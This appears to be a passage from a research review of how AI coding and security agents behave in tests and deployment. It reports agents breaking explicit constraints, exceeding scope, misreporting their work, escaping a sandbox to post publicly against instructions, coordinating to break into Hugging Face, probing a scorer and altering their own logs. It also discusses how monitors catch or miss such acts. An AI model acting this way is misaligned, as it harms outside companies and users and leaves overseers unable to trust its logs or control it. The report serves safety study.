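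The first two percentages would match 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If those counts are right, the 95% confidence intervals are 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so a real difference is likely but its size is uncertain. The zero for GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence because it comes from a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

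AISI also tested whether unclear instructions caused this behaviour by rewriting them to specify that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. In some transcripts, it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, for example because it considered the action harmless.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A reviewer who counted requests for permission as a sign of caution would have rated Astra the most careful of the three, although it completed the most attacks.

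AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed that the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. It might act more freely if it believes nobody can get hurt, or more carefully if it suspects someone is testing it. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion, describing Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings, although they do appear in the system card, which describes the model's testing.

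Both results can be correct because OpenAI's figure covers internal coding work, while AISI recreated a hard cybersecurity task in which an earlier model had already broken the rules. Astra may overstep less often than Sol in ordinary work but more often when its task is to attack something. OpenAI's result is therefore more relevant to a company that wants an agent to repair code, and AISI's to one that wants an agent for security testing.

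## Records of deployed agents and investigations of incidents

Outside a benchmark, a developer may ask an agent for a change that nobody has written tests for, correct the agent halfway through and finish the work by hand. The same task rarely comes up twice, so researchers can't compare repeated runs or estimate how hard the task was. The logs may also contain passwords, customer data and private code, so few outsiders can read them.

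The developers' public repair may not be enough to determine whether an agent succeeded. In *A Time-Based Visualization for Agent-Based Codebase Interactions*, Kawamoto, Higo and Kula ran one agent ten times on a real bug in the data-analysis program Metabase, where a settings panel scrolled when it should not have. The agent tried three kinds of repair, and the developers chose a fourth. Several of the agent's repairs may be acceptable, but a strict comparison with the developers' patch would reject them all.

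### Sessions from one research group

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, published about 4,300 sessions in which their own group at the University of Washington used Claude Code and Codex for its daily work. The sessions contain 433,000 tool calls, or about 100 per session. The median request took about 38 seconds, but the average was about four minutes because a few requests ran much longer. Users took a median of 1.4 minutes and an average of 46.7 minutes to send their next request.

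Shell commands made up 76% of the tool calls, file edits 11%, and file reads and searches 9%. To protect private content, the group removed the inputs and outputs of tool calls before publishing the data. An outside researcher can therefore see that an agent ran a shell command, but not whether the command tested the code, edited a file or deleted a folder. Researchers need this information to apply most of the action vocabularies they use on benchmark logs.

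Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns in the data reflect their own projects and habits. The data are still useful for their main purpose, helping engineers design faster servers for coding agents.

### Autonomy and success in Claude Code

Anthropic has far more sessions, but its privacy rules prevent even its own researchers from reading the data behind its figures. The researchers rely on Claude to classify the sessions, and they publish only totals.

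Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, though this figure has since fallen somewhat. METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5's time horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the agent works.

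New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, which could explain part of the trend.

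Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' own agents made through its API, the service that lets outside software use Claude. Claude classified 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure can't be converted into a rate per session, because Anthropic sees each API call in isolation and can't tell how the irreversible actions were distributed across sessions. If an agent took 100 actions per session and each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of its sessions would contain at least one such action, but the share would be much lower if the irreversible actions were concentrated in a few sessions.

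Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 complete Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic did not know what happened to the code afterwards, so Claude read each transcript and judged whether the user had succeeded. A "verified" success also needed hard evidence, such as a commit or passing tests.

| User's apparent expertise in the task | Verified success | At least partial success |
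|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

The success rate depends more on how success is defined than on the user's expertise. The ratings of expertise and success also overlap, because Claude judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify. A user who requests a test run looks more expert and is also more likely to leave evidence of a verified success. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value, but this does not remove the overlap.

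### Corrections by developers

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched developers' messages to their agents for evidence that the agents had failed. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. Most were chat histories that developers had added to public projects, and the rest came from SWE-chat, a dataset of sessions by developers who agreed to public logging.

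GPT-5.4 searched the sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In a second pass, it discarded 46% of these findings for lack of evidence, which left 16,118 episodes. Two annotators checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine. An episode can involve several types of problem:

| Problem | Share of episodes in code editors | Share of episodes on the command line |
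|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| It wrote faulty code | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| It misreported its own work | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| It went beyond the request | 11.5% | 7.8% |

Only a minority of the episodes involve faulty code, which is what a pass rate is meant to detect. An agent may lose no points on a benchmark for ignoring a request to wait for approval or for reporting that a failed upload succeeded.

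In the table, broken constraints make up a larger share of episodes on the command line than in code editors, but they are less frequent per message. Developers objected about 13 times per 100 messages in editors and 5 times on the command line, so broken constraints come to roughly 4.3 per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 on the command line. One command-line message may set off more work, so the comparison could change if the rate were measured per action.

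The measured rate of objections also depends on how an objection is defined. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier study of SWE-chat in which users pushed back in 41% of turns, about eight times the rate they found in command-line sessions. Tang and colleagues counted episodes, which can span several turns, and kept only well-supported cases.

About 90% of the episodes only created extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, and 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as one in which an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. That count is approximate because GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' in just 64% of a sample of 100.

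The low share of serious damage doesn't show that the agents would be safe without supervision. Developers were watching, and many may have stopped a mistake before it spread. Problems they missed, or fixed without comment, are not in the data.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of objections fell, while broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Agents didn't necessarily break more constraints. For example, if objections fell from 10 to 6 per 100 messages and the share about constraints rose from 30% to 45%, objections about constraints would still fall from 3 to 2.7 per 100 messages.

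Tang and colleagues released all their labels but published the developers' words only for projects with permissive licences. Outsiders can therefore recalculate the totals, but they can check only some of the labels against the original evidence.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Investigators of a serious incident may get much fuller records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they began exchanging messages through an internal server that supplies software packages.

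Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had two main sets of records:

- about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which they reassembled into more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and full reasoning of one agent.

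Investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The board started on the evening of 8 July. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Hundreds of agents turned to the attack on 11 July, many runs ended early on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July.

The order of these events is well supported, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages and estimated from the results that their transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The exact times are less certain, because the transcripts lacked timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them.

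Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so agents using GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators checked samples of this work and found serious errors. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. A third summarised a malicious code submission without making clear that the submission's description was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no case of it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

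We can't tell from these records how often agents behave this way. The 700 agents that joined the attack were 58% of the 1,200 examined, but OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts because they mentioned the board. It had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, 3.5% joined the attack, and if there were 50,000, 1.4% did. Even those rates would not predict how many agents would join an attack in the next evaluation, because the agents recruited one another. There might have been no attack without the board, and more agents might have joined if the message had been more persuasive.

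### Why the agents attacked

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI gives a similar explanation in its technical report, saying that agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues instead write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the test was scored.

Their main evidence is that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. Many were confident that their tasks were impossible to solve as intended. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. An agent in that position would gain little from a stolen answer but could use information about the scorer.

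This argument makes the scoring explanation more convincing for the main attack, but it does not establish every agent's motive, because some also reasoned that they should help their peers. Analysis agents selected and summarised much of the evidence, and Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries may be too charitable.

The two explanations may also fit different stages of the incident. According to OpenAI, agents were already requesting evaluation material hosted on Hugging Face on 8 July, three days before the main attack. Some may have started by looking for answers and turned to the scorer later.

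### Conflicting accounts of altered records

The two reports also differ on whether agents falsified their own logs. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts (about 7%) in which an agent had altered the record of a tool call. All of these were small, obvious tests, though more extensive changes might have been harder to detect. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

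Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts that METR received, or if OpenAI's review missed the altered calls. Neither report resolves this. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their assignment. Researchers can replay runs from some benchmark logs, but replaying these runs would be impractical because they involved live systems at other companies.

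OpenAI also set the dates for the investigation, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. A reader commenting on the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to these terms and called for access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

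The assignment did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI reviewed this itself and found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that the training process had rewarded them for it in some cases. Outside researchers have not confirmed this explanation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR expects a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

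### Recorded but not detected

OpenAI's systems recorded warning signs long before anyone understood them. Its report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training leave notes for one another on the package server |
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the notes and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decide not to stop it |
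| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents had gained administrator access to the server |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with new restrictions |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to link its own agents to the break-in |

OpenAI made that link about 55 days after its staff first noticed the agents' messages. Different people had seen parts of the evidence, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise the messages were important. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

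The signs look clearer now that we know what followed. To judge whether staff should have recognised them, an outsider would also need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, which OpenAI doesn't report.

The delay can be even longer. OpenAI did not learn until August what one agent had done in June on a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme.

### A public post against instructions

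OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller incident with an internal model built to work for very long periods. OpenAI was testing it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model's instructions were to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's rules were to submit them in a pull request on GitHub.

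The model spent about an hour finding a way around its sandbox and then opened a public pull request. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other contestants had already seen the idea and used it in their own entries. Earlier models had given up on the pull request when the sandbox blocked them.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. A monitor that judges each action separately may approve every step of a plan the user would have rejected. OpenAI then restored limited access.

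OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier cases. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and missed only minor ones, but gives no numbers. Because OpenAI had used observed failures to develop the safeguards, the replay is a weak test of how they would handle a new kind of failure. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access returned, which is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have detected it.

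### From benchmark to deployment

OpenAI expects the behaviour in the Hugging Face incident to be much rarer in its products. In preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they used a production harness and its standard instructions. This is plausible, since the harness strongly affects other agent behaviour. But the experiments still used ExploitGym, and "could fall" may describe the best result. OpenAI's report also attributes the reduction to ChatGPT's harness in one place and to Codex's in another. If the rate started at 1%, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 cases in a million runs.

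Impossible tasks may also make a benchmark unrepresentative. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

Real requests can be impossible too, for example when a file is missing, but an agent can usually ask the user what to do. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The rate of rule-breaking in ExploitGym may therefore be too high an estimate for supervised agents, and a better estimate for agents that work unattended.

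The ExploitGym agents identified their task as a test and reasoned at length about its scorer, but they still attacked a real company. A model that identifies a test may act more freely or more carefully than it would in ordinary use, so a benchmark can overstate or understate the risk. This also applies to GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks.

Researchers can't yet estimate the size of this effect from the field data, because most of Tang and colleagues' sessions don't identify the model and so can't be compared with benchmark runs by the same agent stack. A more direct test would be to give opening requests from real sessions to the same stack in a sandbox and compare how often it broke constraints in each setting. The sandbox runs would lack the developers' later corrections, so the comparison would have to stop where the developer first stepped in.
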